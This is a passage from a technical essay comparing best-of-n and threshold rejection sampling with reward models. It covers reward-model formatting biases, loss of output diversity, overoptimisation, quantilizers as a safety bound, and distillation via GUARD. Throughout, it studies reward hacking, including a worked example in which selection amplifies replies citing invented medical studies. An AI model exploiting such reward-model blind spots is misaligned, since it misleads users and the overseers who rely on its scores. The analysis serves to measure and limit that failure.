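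Some reward models strongly favor certain formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took replies with a given feature, removed only that feature, and compared the scores each reward model gave the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each feature, and an unbiased model would score each version higher half the time. ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, scored the version with bold text higher 98% of the time. Another, FsfairX, favored bold text 95.5% of the time and lists 68.5% of the time, but emojis only 15% of the time, so selecting with it would tend to filter out replies with emojis. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also identifies the number of paragraphs as a suspect feature, along with length, exclamation marks and bold text.

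A small amount of data can create such a preference. When Zhang and colleagues added biased pairs amounting to 0.7% of the training data, a reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. They found that best-of-n easily exploits these biases, since changing a reply's format is usually easier than improving its quality. But the percentages overstate the effect on a real batch of candidates, because the two versions in the tests had identical content. Candidates in a batch also differ in quality, which can outweigh the formatting.

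A reward model that favours a style also favours the content that tends to come in that style. For example, a language model asked how to support a bereaved friend might list practical tasks, such as cooking meals and helping with paperwork, or write a paragraph about listening. A reward model that scores lists higher will favour the practical advice, even if it was never meant to judge which advice is better. Threshold rejection also shifts the balance towards lists if they pass more often than paragraphs, as in the earlier example of short replies. Similarly, filtering with a toxicity classifier can remove text about particular groups of people.

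The loss of diversity also depends on how much of a reply the reward constrains. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average when rewarded for following instructions, but 88% when rewarded for correct code.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known measurements come from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on example summaries of Reddit posts, then compared this model with an RLHF version of it and with best-of-16 selection from its outputs. Their diversity measures included the number of distinct sequences of one to five words, corrected for length, and 1 minus the average similarity between vectors that represent each text's meaning. A third measure, how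 often sentences from different outputs contradict rather than imply each other, showed no meaningful difference between the models.

Kirk and colleagues applied these measures in two ways. To measure diversity on one prompt, they drew 16 summaries of the same post and repeated this for 500 posts. To measure diversity across prompts, they took one summary of each post. Best-of-16 was at least as diverse across prompts as the fine-tuned model on the first two measures. They concluded that using a reward model can't by itself explain why RLHF reduces diversity across prompts.

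They didn't measure best-of-n's diversity on a single prompt, which is what this section has been about. Doing so with the same design would have taken 128,000 generations, because each of the 8,000 summaries needs 16 draws. Their further tests, on a family of older models called OPT, show why one kind of diversity can't stand in for the other. These are the results for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, where higher numbers mean more diversity:

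| Model | Word sequences, one prompt | Meaning, one prompt | Word sequences, across prompts | Meaning, across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| RLHF | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Best-of-64 | not measured | not measured | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The RLHF model produced nearly the same summary every time it was given the same post, but its summaries of different posts looked exactly as varied as the fine-tuned model's, because the posts themselves differed. Best-of-64 could therefore have good diversity scores across prompts despite a severe loss of variety on each prompt.

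Kirk and colleagues also tried to recover diversity by increasing the KL penalty in RLHF training, which keeps the trained model closer to its starting point, but the diversity of outputs for a single prompt fell. They studied training rather than filtering, but their result is another reason not to treat a small KL divergence as proof that outputs are diverse.

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) used the type-token ratio to measure how best-of-2 affects the diversity of watermarked text, which carries a hidden statistical signature that identifies it as machine-written. The ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, counted here over all the outputs in a test set. For Llama 3.1 8B, best-of-2 raised the ratio by about 3%, from 0.1000 to 0.1034 with one watermarking method and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 with another. For Phi-3-mini, the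 ratio fell by 4 to 6%, from 0.1201 to 0.1132 with the first method and from 0.1230 to 0.1184 with the second.

The paper takes these mixed results as evidence that selection preserves diversity across a dataset, and argues that this is the kind of diversity users experience. That is true for one person who asks many different questions, but not for many people who ask the same one. The test used n = 2, the smallest n that selects at all, so it is weak evidence about stronger selection. The watermark also adds randomness to the choice of words, which the paper gives as one reason diversity might survive.

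*Latent-Kernel Discrete Flow Maps for Few-Step Generation* (2026) reports a larger drop in diversity for an unusual text generator made of eight components. Taking the best of eight draws from the strongest component gave the best quality score, but the entropy of the words it used was 4.42, compared with 4.96 for the full mixture and about 5.6 for human-written text. The paper attributes a substantial part of the apparent gain in quality to this loss of diversity. Using one component instead of eight could also have lowered the entropy.

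No study appears to have measured how diverse the outputs of both filters are on the same prompts. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) comes closest, but it compares the filters on quality. The researchers drew five pieces of reasoning for each training example and kept either the first that improved the system's predictions at all or the one that improved them most. A recommender trained on the best of five scored 37% higher on a standard ranking measure than one trained on the first acceptable piece. The researchers did not check how varied the chosen pieces were.

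So the argument that thresholds preserve more variety rests on the mathematics above, which applies only to mild thresholds. A fair experiment would match the two filters on win rate and collect many replies to each prompt. The difference might be small in practice, because the model's replies may not vary much even before filtering. *Creative Priming* cites a 2025 finding that replies to the same prompt typically have an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same.

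### One user or many

Someone who needs one good answer has little reason to care about diversity. The dinner suggestions score 0.69 on average with the threshold at 0.5 and 0.88 with best-of-16, and the person cooking doesn't benefit when other people get different suggestions. If a question has a single right answer, such as a unit conversion, different answers mean that some are wrong. In Kirk and colleagues' summarisation tests, GPT-4 judged the best-of-16 summaries better than those from either the fine-tuned model or the RLHF model.

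One reply can also contain several options. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* re-examined reports that alignment makes models less diverse, and found that two changes largely explain the drop. Aligned models left out irrelevant and unhelpful content, and they wrote longer replies that covered what several samples from the base model would have said. If a reward model scored such replies highly, the filter might select one that recommends all four safe dinners. Replies would then vary less from user to user, but each user would have more to choose from.

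The case against concentration is strongest for suggestions that lose value as more people receive them, such as story plots, research ideas and essay topics. A reward model scores one reply at a time, so it can't lower a plot's score because 800 other people have already received it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that plain fine-tuned models may be preferable for writing stories and for generating varied attacks to test a model's safety.

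In the dinner example, two people who ask separately get the same dish 31% of the time with the threshold, 30% with best-of-4 and 69% with best-of-16. If the risotto recipe contains an error, the error reaches 11% of users with the threshold and 81% with best-of-16.

Variety can also help a single user who can try several answers. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) describes a group of problems that a model can't tell apart. The usual method gives the right answer, A, for 70% of them, but the other 30% have a subtle condition that makes the answer B. If the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, A is still its most common answer, so a majority vote does as well as always answering A. On a problem where B is right, ten attempts will include B at least once 97% of the time, whereas a model that always answers A would never produce it.

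If the reward model also can't detect the subtle condition and ranks every A above every B, best-of-4 returns B only when all four draws are B, which happens 0.8% of the time. Ten runs of best-of-4 would include B only 8% of the time. A threshold that accepts both answers leaves B at 30% of the outputs.

A developer who wants better replies without sending everyone the same one can use the combined filter described earlier, which returns the better of two passing replies. With the threshold at 0.5, this filter takes 2.2 draws on average, never suggests walnut pesto, and has a win rate of 68%. Its entropy is 1.37 nats, more than either the threshold alone or best-of-4, and two people get the same dish 26% of the time. Replies stay this varied because the dish the base model suggests most often has the lowest score of the four safe ones. If that dish also scored highest, choosing the better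 of two would concentrate replies on it.

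## What happens when the reward model is wrong

With a correct reward model, best-of-n gets almost the highest win rate possible for its divergence from the base model. But reward models make mistakes, and both filters can make those mistakes more common in the outputs they keep.

Suppose a language model answers medical questions, and one reply in a thousand cites a study that doesn't exist. The reward model ranks these replies highest, while people would rank them lowest. It ranks all other replies as people would.

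A set of outputs with base probability p has probability at most np under best-of-n and at most p/w under threshold rejection, by the density ratio limits derived earlier. Taking more draws raises only the best-of-n limit. In the table, the true win rate is the win rate as judged by people.

| Filter | Replies with invented studies | Win rate by score | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.0% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
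| Best-of-31 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 93.9% |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 99.0% | 89.6% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63.2% | 99.9% | 36.8% |
| Threshold, top 10% | 1.0% | 95.0% | 94.1% |
| Threshold, top 1% | 10.0% | 99.5% | 89.6% |

The true win rate of best-of-n peaks at n = 31 and then falls, while the win rate by score keeps rising. A threshold can also be too strict. If a share δ of replies have the flaw and w is at least δ, the threshold's true win rate is

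1 − w/2 − δ/w + δ.

Lowering w reduces the loss from mediocre replies, w/2, but increases the loss from invented studies, δ/w. The best w is √(2δ), or about 4.5% here, which gives a true win rate of 95.6%.

When a threshold and best-of-n have the same win rate by score, 1/w = (n + 1)/2, so the most a threshold can multiply the frequency of errors is about half the most that best-of-n can. These maximums describe the worst case, in which the errors are at the very top of the ranking. For example, a top-10% threshold and best-of-19 have the same win rate by score. If the invented studies are at the very top, the threshold makes them 10 times as common and best-of-19 makes them nearly 19 times as common. If they are spread evenly over the top tenth, the threshold still makes them 10 times as common, but best-of-19 makes them only about 8.6 times as common.

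### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard account of overoptimisation in the 2022 scaling-law paper mentioned earlier. As selection gets stronger, the score keeps rising, but true quality peaks and then declines. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) cite that paper for the point that overoptimisation requires both a flawed reward model and selection strong enough for the damage to outweigh the gain. In the medical example, the reward model is just as wrong at n = 10 as at n = 1,000, but at n = 10 more selection still helps.

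Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of elementary-school maths problems whose answers are easy to check. They generated about 20,000 replies per problem, then simulated best-of-n by drawing subsamples. With OASST, a small reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy rose with n and then fell, while the chosen reply's score kept rising.

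The next table gives the paper's results for the language model Phi-3-Mini with 8,192 draws, as the percentage increase in accuracy over the unfiltered model. MATH is a set of harder problems. The "pessimistic" columns show results for the paper's alternative to best-of-n.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
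| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 for MATH, so most of the differences between the two methods could be noise. The clear exception is OASST on GSM8K, where best-of-n did worse than no filter. With the better reward models, the gain over the unfiltered model was still large even at 8,192 draws.

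The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best setting for each task but fixed n at 8,192, probably well past best-of-n's peak in some cases. Sriraman and Block interpret the same experiments as showing that best-of-n with a well-chosen n was mostly either more accurate or needed fewer samples.

### Why more draws make the errors matter more

Huang and colleagues measure a reward model's error by its mean squared difference from the true reward over base-model outputs. Write ε for the square root of that mean, e(y) for the size of the error on output y, and g(y) for the filter's density ratio. The average error on the outputs that the filter returns is the base-model average of g(y) e(y). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

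average of g e ≤ √(average of g² × average of e²) ≤ √n × ε.

The last step holds because the base-model average of g² equals the average of g over the returned outputs, which is at most n. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a reward model with ε = 0.01 could be off by up to 0.1 on average over the outputs that best-of-100 returns. For best-of-10,000 the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1 on this scale.

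A small n also has a cost, because the draws may not include a good output. How large n has to be depends on coverage, written C, which is the average density ratio of a better model that the filter is trying to match. If the aim is always to give the detailed reply about the shirt, for example, C is 10. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n's average true reward falls short of the better model's by at most

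C/n + √n × ε.

Choosing n to balance the two terms gives a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). No method that only samples and scores outputs can guarantee a shortfall much below √C × ε, and Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases best-of-n can't get near that limit for any n. With ε = 0.001 and C close to 1, ε^(2/3) is 0.01 and √C × ε is roughly 0.001.

In best-of-n, n controls both how thoroughly the filter searches and how far it trusts the reward model. The pessimistic method uses a separate setting, β, for trust:

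1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the batch equals 1. This quantity is the target density ratio of each output.
3. Go through N draws in order, accepting each with a probability equal to its target density ratio divided by the largest possible one, (maximum score − λ)/β.
4. Return the first draw accepted. If none is, return one more draw from the base model without filtering it.

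In the shirt example with β = 2, the exact cut-off λ is 3.5. The hot-water reply gets a density ratio of 0, the salt reply 0.75, the blotting reply 1.25 and the detailed reply 2.75. Their filtered probabilities are 0, 0.225, 0.5 and 0.275. The method removes every output that scores below the cut-off, and above it an output's density ratio rises linearly with its score.

Drawing more samples makes the cut-off more accurate without letting the density ratio grow indefinitely, so the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. Accuracy can still fall as N rises if it started above the guaranteed level, but not below that level. With the right β, the method's shortfall is within a constant factor of √C × ε. But the right β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

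### Choosing n when the score gives no warning

The reward model's scores keep rising after the actual quality of the selected replies has peaked, so they can't be used to tell when n has become too large. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues found this again with newer language models in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (October 2026). In their tests, which used 512 stored replies to each of 1,319 GSM8K test problems, accuracy peaked and then fell as n grew, while the average score of the selected replies kept rising.

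You can estimate the true quality of best-of-n from a log in which each prompt has one reply with a known outcome, such as a correct answer or a click. The log contains ordinary replies, so you weight each one by its probability under best-of-n divided by its probability under the language model. This weight, called the density ratio, depends only on n and the reply's reward rank. Extra draws from the language model are enough to estimate the rank, so the method works even when a company doesn't disclose its model's probabilities.

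The estimator also uses a second model that predicts outcomes. It averages the predictions over simulated best-of-n outputs, then corrects that average using the weighted prediction errors on the logged replies. As a result, bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

Schweisthal and colleagues offer two rules for choosing n. The first takes the n with the highest estimated quality. The second is more cautious. For each n, it calculates a lower confidence limit on the improvement over the unfiltered model, then takes the n with the highest limit, or turns filtering off if no limit is above zero. They tested the rules on Qwen3.5-4B, a strong model for these problems, with OASST as a weak reward model. Always using n = 256 often reduced accuracy, and so did relying on the outcome predictions without correction. Both rules did much better, and the cautious one made fewer harmful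 choices than the first.

The estimates are least reliable for large n, where overoptimisation is most likely. Of the 3,973 logged replies, only about 16 are in the top 1/256 of their prompt's ranking, and these receive much of the weight in the estimate at n = 256. With OASST, the 95% confidence intervals for accuracy at that n were 23 to 36 percentage points wide and contained the true value only 85 to 90% of the time. The rules also set a single n for all prompts, although the best n may differ from prompt to prompt.

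### A more favourable verdict on best-of-n

Sriraman and Block changed two parts of the analysis and reached a different conclusion. They measured performance by the true win rate instead of the average true reward, and they measured the reward model's mistakes by its pairwise error, written ε from here on. The pairwise error is the average score over pairs of outputs drawn from the base model. A pair scores 1 if the reward model and the true reward rank the two outputs in opposite orders, a half if only one of them gives a tie, and 0 otherwise.

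A low pairwise error doesn't imply a low squared error, or vice versa. If the reward model's scores are exactly double the true rewards, the pairwise error is zero, but the squared error can be as large as you like. If most outputs have almost the same true reward, a little noise in the scores can scramble their order even though the squared error is close to zero. Pairwise error is closer to how reward models are trained, which is on comparisons, and to how best-of-n uses them.

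In the medical example, the reward model gets a pair wrong when exactly one of the two replies cites an invented study, so the pairwise error ε is about 0.2%. After filtering, each comparison is between a filtered output and one from the base model. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so it can't make these errors more than n times as common. The true win rate therefore differs from the win rate by score by at most nε. For best-of-31, this bound is 6.2 percentage points, and the actual difference is 3.0. The same argument gives a bound of ε/w for a threshold.

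The other source of loss is again that the filter may not find what a better model would produce. Sriraman and Block measure this with the excess

E_M = Σ max(0, t(y) − M p(y)),

where t is the better model, p is the base model and M is a cap on the density ratio. It is the part of t's probability that a filter with that cap can't reach. If t always gives the detailed reply about the shirt, which has base probability 0.1, E_4 is 0.6, and E_M is zero once M reaches 10.

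Their main theorem covers any base model, reward model and better model t. Best-of-n's true win rate falls short of t's by at most a constant times

n ε ln(1/ε) + E_M, with M = n/ln(1/ε).

They also proved that, for any method that only samples and scores outputs, there are cases where the shortfall is at least a constant times the smallest value of Mε + E_M over all M. Best-of-n with the right n matches this lower limit apart from the logarithmic factor, which is about 6 when ε is 0.2%.

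The proof of the lower limit uses a small set of outputs, with base probability at most ε, that are better than their scores indicate. The method behaves the same whichever set this is, so there is a set whose probability it at most doubles. A better model that makes that set M times as likely then outperforms the method by roughly Mε.

Even with a perfect reward model, matching a target distribution whose density ratio reaches M can require about M samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Best-of-n is therefore also close to optimal in the number of samples it uses.

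### The best capped filter is a threshold

Best-of-n still fails when n is too large, so Sriraman and Block looked for a filter that stays safe as the number of draws grows. Suppose scores lie between 0 and R, and choose the distribution q that maximises

average score − R × Σ max(0, q(y) − M p(y)).

The penalty is zero as long as no output becomes more than M times as likely as it is under the base model. The solution is the base model conditioned on the top 1/M of scores (Lemma 1 in the paper). This is threshold rejection with the threshold at a quantile and w = 1/M.

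Raising an output's probability above the cap of M times its base probability adds at most R per unit to the average score but incurs a penalty of exactly R per unit, so it never helps. There is no penalty below the cap, so the best plan is to raise the highest-scoring output to its cap, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which happens after the top 1/M of the base model's outputs.

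Sriraman and Block sample from this distribution approximately, without knowing the threshold in advance. They draw N outputs, rank them by score and return one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With N = 100 and M = 10, they pick at random from the ten best. When N is at most M, they always return the top-scoring output, which is ordinary best-of-n.

No output becomes more than M times as likely, however large N is. An output appears N times on average for each unit of base probability, and even if it always makes the top group, the filter picks it with a chance of at most M/N. The guaranteed shortfall in true win rate is therefore at most a constant times

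E_M + Mε + 1/N.

Only the last term depends on N, and it shrinks. In the medical example with M = 10, the true win rates are:

| Draws per reply | Best-of-n | Random pick from the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 94.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 94.1% |

With 100 draws, the new rule does slightly worse than best-of-31, so it protects against the harm from too many draws but doesn't reduce the number of draws. If the developer already knows the threshold, drawing until one output passes gives 94.1% with an average of 10 draws.

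M still needs tuning. In this example, M = 22 would give a true win rate of 95.6%, but M = 100 would give 89.6% and M = 1,000 would return almost nothing but invented studies. The right M depends on the reward model's error, which extra draws don't reveal. Sriraman and Block therefore expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a developer can tune n and then leave it alone. Their paper has no experiments, so how the rule performs with real reward models is an open question.

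The guarantees also extend to comparisons against another model, as in benchmarks that measure win rate against a strong model. If no output is more than L times as likely under that model as under the base model, the effect of the reward model's errors can be up to L times as large.

### Why the two papers disagree

The theorems don't contradict each other, because outputs that are very rare under the base model can greatly change the average true reward but, like the rare, huge scores discussed earlier, barely affect the win rate. The cases where best-of-n fails in Huang and colleagues' analysis involve such outputs.

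The top-quantile rule can also outperform the pessimistic method. Sriraman and Block constructed cases in which the pessimistic method's shortfall in win rate is many times that of the top-quantile rule, even with the best β. The pessimistic method depends on the gaps between scores, which can be badly wrong even when the order is nearly right. A small pairwise error also doesn't guarantee a small loss of average reward.

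When every answer is either right or wrong, average reward and win rate measure the same thing, and both papers find that tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal. Huang and colleagues suggest this explains the small differences in their experiments, where they marked only the final answer. The choice between the papers depends on what the developer wants. I find the win-rate analysis more convincing for chat replies judged in pairs, but not for tasks where one failure can far outweigh many small improvements.

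### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the top-quantile rule for AI agents in a paper for a 2016 workshop, before the rule was used with language models. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a base distribution over actions, such as what people usually do, and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution (the top 10% if q = 0.1).

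Taylor's safety guarantee covers costs that nobody has written down. Let c(y) be the harm that output y does, which can be any amount from zero upwards. The filter makes no output more than 1/q times as likely, so

average harm after filtering ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the base model.

With q = 0.1, the filter's outputs are on average at most ten times as harmful as the base model's. The proof makes no assumptions about the reward model, so the bound holds even if the reward model gives harmful outputs higher scores. The same bound holds for best-of-n with n in place of 1/q, but it gets worse with every extra draw.

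*When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains Taylor's further result that quantilizing gives the highest average score of any rule with the same cap on the density ratio. Lemma 1, published about ten years after Taylor's result, shows the same for selecting the top 1/M. At q = 1, quantilizing just samples from the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes pure maximisation, with no useful limit on harm.

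*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one. The choice is very likely safe even if nobody has checked any particular apple, whereas optimising as hard as possible might leave only bad apples to choose from. But like best-of-n's ceiling, quantilizing's bound gives little protection if harmful outputs are already common in the base model.

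Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. If a filter picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of choices can become ten billion times as likely, which matters if the harm comes from the combination. If each step does its own separate harm, and earlier choices don't affect later ones, the total harm is still at most ten times the base model's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to an agent whose actions affect its later situation. It also gives an algorithm for calculating the agent's policy, a task that isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

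### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n, the softer version mentioned earlier, can also limit the damage from reward model errors. It picks one of the n draws at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × score). At β = 0 it returns an ordinary base-model output, and as β grows it approaches best-of-n.

If the score is the reward rank, soft best-of-n approaches exponential tilting of the rank as n grows. The density ratio at the top rank approaches β/(1 − e^(−β)), which is about 8 for β = 8. In the medical example, invented studies would therefore become about eight times as common, and drawing more samples would not increase that much further.

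Aminian and colleagues tested this with Olmo-2 1B, a small language model, on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. They used another language model as the judge and 256 replies per prompt to convert the scores to ranks. With ArmoRM, the strong reward model, ordinary best-of-n did not overoptimise. With Beaver 7B, a weaker one, harmlessness fell at large n, and soft selection reduced the fall. The effects with the weak reward model were small, however, with scores between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a normalised scale, compared with about 0.50 to 0.85 for the strong one.

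Tempering uses the base model's own probabilities as a second opinion. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, choose among the draws with probability proportional to

p(y)^(α − 1) × exp(β × score).

Setting α above 1 favours outputs that are likely under the base model, which helps if the reward model's worst errors are on unusual outputs. α and β are tuned on a small set of prompts with known answers, and β can become negative if higher rewards tend to go with worse answers. In tests on multiple-choice questions about images and on maths problems, the tuned weights made selection more robust to reward hacking while preserving performance. In longer text, α above 1 would also favour short replies, because every extra token lowers a text's probability. This did not affect the image questions, because the model answered them with a single letter.

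Wang and colleagues' method can also combine several models, but this helps much less if they make the same mistakes. In a simplified version of their calculation for yes/no questions, one model is right 84% of the time. Four such models with independent errors are right 98% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, four are right 90% of the time, and adding more would never raise that above 92%.

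### Errors near the bar

The cap on the density ratio limits how much a threshold can amplify an error in the reward model, but the threshold doesn't correct the error once an output has passed. The penalty in Lemma 1 is zero for any density ratio up to M, so the solution gives every accepted output a ratio of M, including outputs that barely pass.

Suppose 10% of a model's replies are bad. The reward model puts a fifth of the bad replies above the bar by mistake, and a tenth of the good ones below it. The threshold accepts 83% of replies, and 2.4% of those it returns are bad (0.02/0.83), no matter how many draws the developer can afford. Whether best-of-n does better depends on where the wrongly accepted replies rank:

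| Rank of the wrongly accepted replies | Threshold | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the bar | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| At the very top | 2.4% | 4.6% | 7.8% |

The figures are the share of returned replies that are bad, assuming that the other bad replies rank at the bottom. If the reward model's mistakes are bad replies that score just above the threshold, best-of-n usually discards them for something better. But when the reward model has a blind spot that gives bad replies its highest scores, best-of-n selects for those replies. A developer can find out which case applies by having people check some replies that score just above the threshold and some with the highest scores.

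The threshold also rejects every good reply that scores below it. In this example, those replies make up 9% of what the base model writes. Users may not notice if similar replies pass. But if the reward model wrongly scores the only correct solution to a hard problem below the threshold, drawing more samples will never return it. Best-of-n still has at least a small chance of returning it.

If the filter accepted each failing draw with probability 1/20, every reply the model can produce would remain possible. In this example, good replies that the reward model wrongly scored below the threshold would make up 0.5% of the output, and the share of bad replies would rise from 2.4% to 2.9%.

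## Training a model to imitate threshold rejection

Filtering can take many draws when few outputs pass. Kim and colleagues had Gemma-2B, a small open-weight language model, write 30-token texts with no prompt, and accepted only those containing the string "amazing". About 0.23% passed, so threshold rejection took 435 draws on average for each text it returned. A developer who needs thousands of outputs may prefer to do much of that searching once, by distillation, which means training a model so that a single draw from it resembles an output of the filter and is more likely to pass.

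### Fine-tuning on accepted outputs

The simplest recipe is to draw many outputs from the base model, throw away those that fail, and fine-tune the model on the rest. Write m for the model in training. Fine-tuning lowers the average of −ln m(y) over the accepted outputs. These follow the conditional distribution q, so with enough of them the average is

−Σ q(y) ln m(y) = KL(q ‖ m) + H(q).

Because the entropy H(q) doesn't depend on m, fine-tuning on accepted outputs minimises forward KL to the threshold filter's distribution, which penalises the model for missing acceptable outputs.

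Drawing the same number of outputs for every prompt produces more training examples for easy prompts, where outputs pass the threshold more often. If half of outputs pass on one prompt and one in a thousand on another, 10,000 draws from each produce 5,000 training examples for the first and 10 for the second. Drawing until each prompt has the same number of accepted outputs fixes the imbalance, but nearly all of the computing time then goes to the hard prompts.

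In the "amazing" test, a budget of 800,000 draws yields only about 1,840 accepted texts. Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such texts improved the model at first and then reached a plateau. They attribute the plateau to the shortage of examples and a growing mismatch between the model in training and the base model, which still supplies all the samples. They also expect fine-tuning to be especially inefficient when the aim is to avoid something. If the rule is that a text must not contain the word "bad", no training example contains the word, so the model never sees what it should avoid.

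### Why some failures remain

Fine-tuning cannot bring the failure rate to exactly zero. At each step, a language model computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each token's probability proportional to e^z. Since e^z is always positive, every token has some probability, and so does every text. Kim and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to other methods that only adjust the model's parameters, including reinforcement learning.

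A developer could set a forbidden token's probability to zero by hand. As with the invalid tokens discussed earlier, this guarantees that the output follows the rule but changes the distribution, because openings that tend to lead to the forbidden token remain as common as before.

To match the filter exactly, a model would have to compute at every token how likely the finished text is to pass. Kim and colleagues proved that, if P differs from NP, this is sometimes impossible for any efficient model that writes token by token. P is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's length. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

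The proof uses an NP problem called 3SAT. A 3SAT formula puts a list of conditions on variables that are each true or false, and the question is whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. Checking one assignment is easy, but a fast method for deciding whether a solution exists would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take a base model that can write any formula, followed by a # sign and any assignment, whether or not the assignment is a solution.
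2. Accept a text only if its assignment satisfies its formula. This check is fast.
3. The filtered distribution now gives positive probability to a formula only if the formula has a solution.
4. Suppose that an efficient token-by-token model had this distribution. Feed it any formula and multiply the probabilities that it gives to the formula's tokens. The product is positive exactly when a solution exists, so the model would solve 3SAT quickly, and P would equal NP.

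The theorem shows that hard cases exist, but it doesn't show that the "amazing" example is one of them. Some constraints are easy to match exactly. For example, if every text must begin with a given phrase, the model can start from that phrase. The proof also depends on the difference between zero and a tiny positive probability, so it doesn't rule out a model that fails once in a billion outputs.

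### Filtering the trained model

Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, trains a model to approximate the target distribution, then applies threshold rejection to that model's outputs. Rejection guarantees that every accepted output meets the threshold, and training saves compute because fewer outputs are rejected. However, the accepted outputs may not match the target distribution exactly.

Let v be the trained model's acceptance rate. After filtering, its distribution is f(y) = m(y)/v for acceptable outputs. Substituting v f(y) for m(y) gives

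KL(q ‖ m) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / (v f(y)) ) = KL(q ‖ f) + ln(1/v).

The first term on the right is the distortion left in the final outputs. The second is the logarithm of the average number of draws. Neither can be negative, so the forward KL on the left is an upper bound on each, and reducing it lowers that bound.

In the shirt example, suppose training produces a model that gives the hot-water, salt, blotting and detailed replies with probabilities 0.04, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.16. Its forward KL from the threshold filter is 0.053 nats. Filtering its outputs takes 1.04 draws on average, which accounts for 0.041 nats, and the other 0.012 nats are distortion. The detailed reply makes up 16.7% of the final outputs instead of 12.5%, and more filtering with the same threshold wouldn't correct that.

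For the untrained base model, the distortion is zero and all the divergence comes from wasted draws. In the "amazing" test, that divergence is ln 435, or 6.07 nats. Kim and colleagues also tried a crude rule that lets the model write 29 tokens and, if "amazing" hasn't appeared, adds it as the thirtieth. This rule never needs a second draw, but its divergence from the target is 6.06 nats, all of it distortion. It puts the word at the very end of more than 99% of texts, whereas the exact filter spreads it fairly evenly across positions.

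### Sampling from the model in training

GUARD's preferred training method is the distributional policy gradient (DPG), which draws its examples from the model in training instead of the base model. Each step works like this:

1. Draw an output y from the current model.
2. If it fails, give it weight 0. If it passes, give it weight q(y)/m(y), which equals p(y)/(w m(y)).
3. Adjust the parameters to raise ln m(y), by an amount proportional to the weight.

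The weights correct for sampling from the trained model instead of the target. In the shirt example, the trained model gives the salt reply less often than the target does, so the reply's weight is 0.375/0.30, or 1.25. The model gives the detailed reply too often, so that reply's weight is 0.78. Averaged over many draws, the update points in the same direction as fine-tuning on samples from the exact filter. Without the weights, a reply that was already too common would supply too many training examples and become even more common.

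The base model's acceptance rate w is unknown, so the algorithm keeps a running estimate of it from the same draws. As the model improves, more of its outputs pass and each batch becomes more informative.

At the start, though, DPG has the same shortage of accepted outputs as fine-tuning. To get more of them, Kim and colleagues give the base model a prompt such as 'Next sentence should contain "amazing".' They draw 10,000 texts this way, fine-tune a copy of the model on the texts that pass, leaving out the prompt, and then train that copy with DPG.

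With this warm start and 800,000 draws for training, the acceptance rate rose from 0.0023 to 0.416, so the final filter needs an average of 2.4 draws per output instead of 435. Training therefore reduces the total number of draws if more than about 1,850 outputs are needed, though this ignores the computation used to update the parameters. The distortion was 0.633 nats, so a text drawn from the exact target is typically a little over half as likely under GUARD as under the target. Every fine-tuned model in the comparison had both a lower acceptance rate and more distortion than at least one warm-start DPG model.

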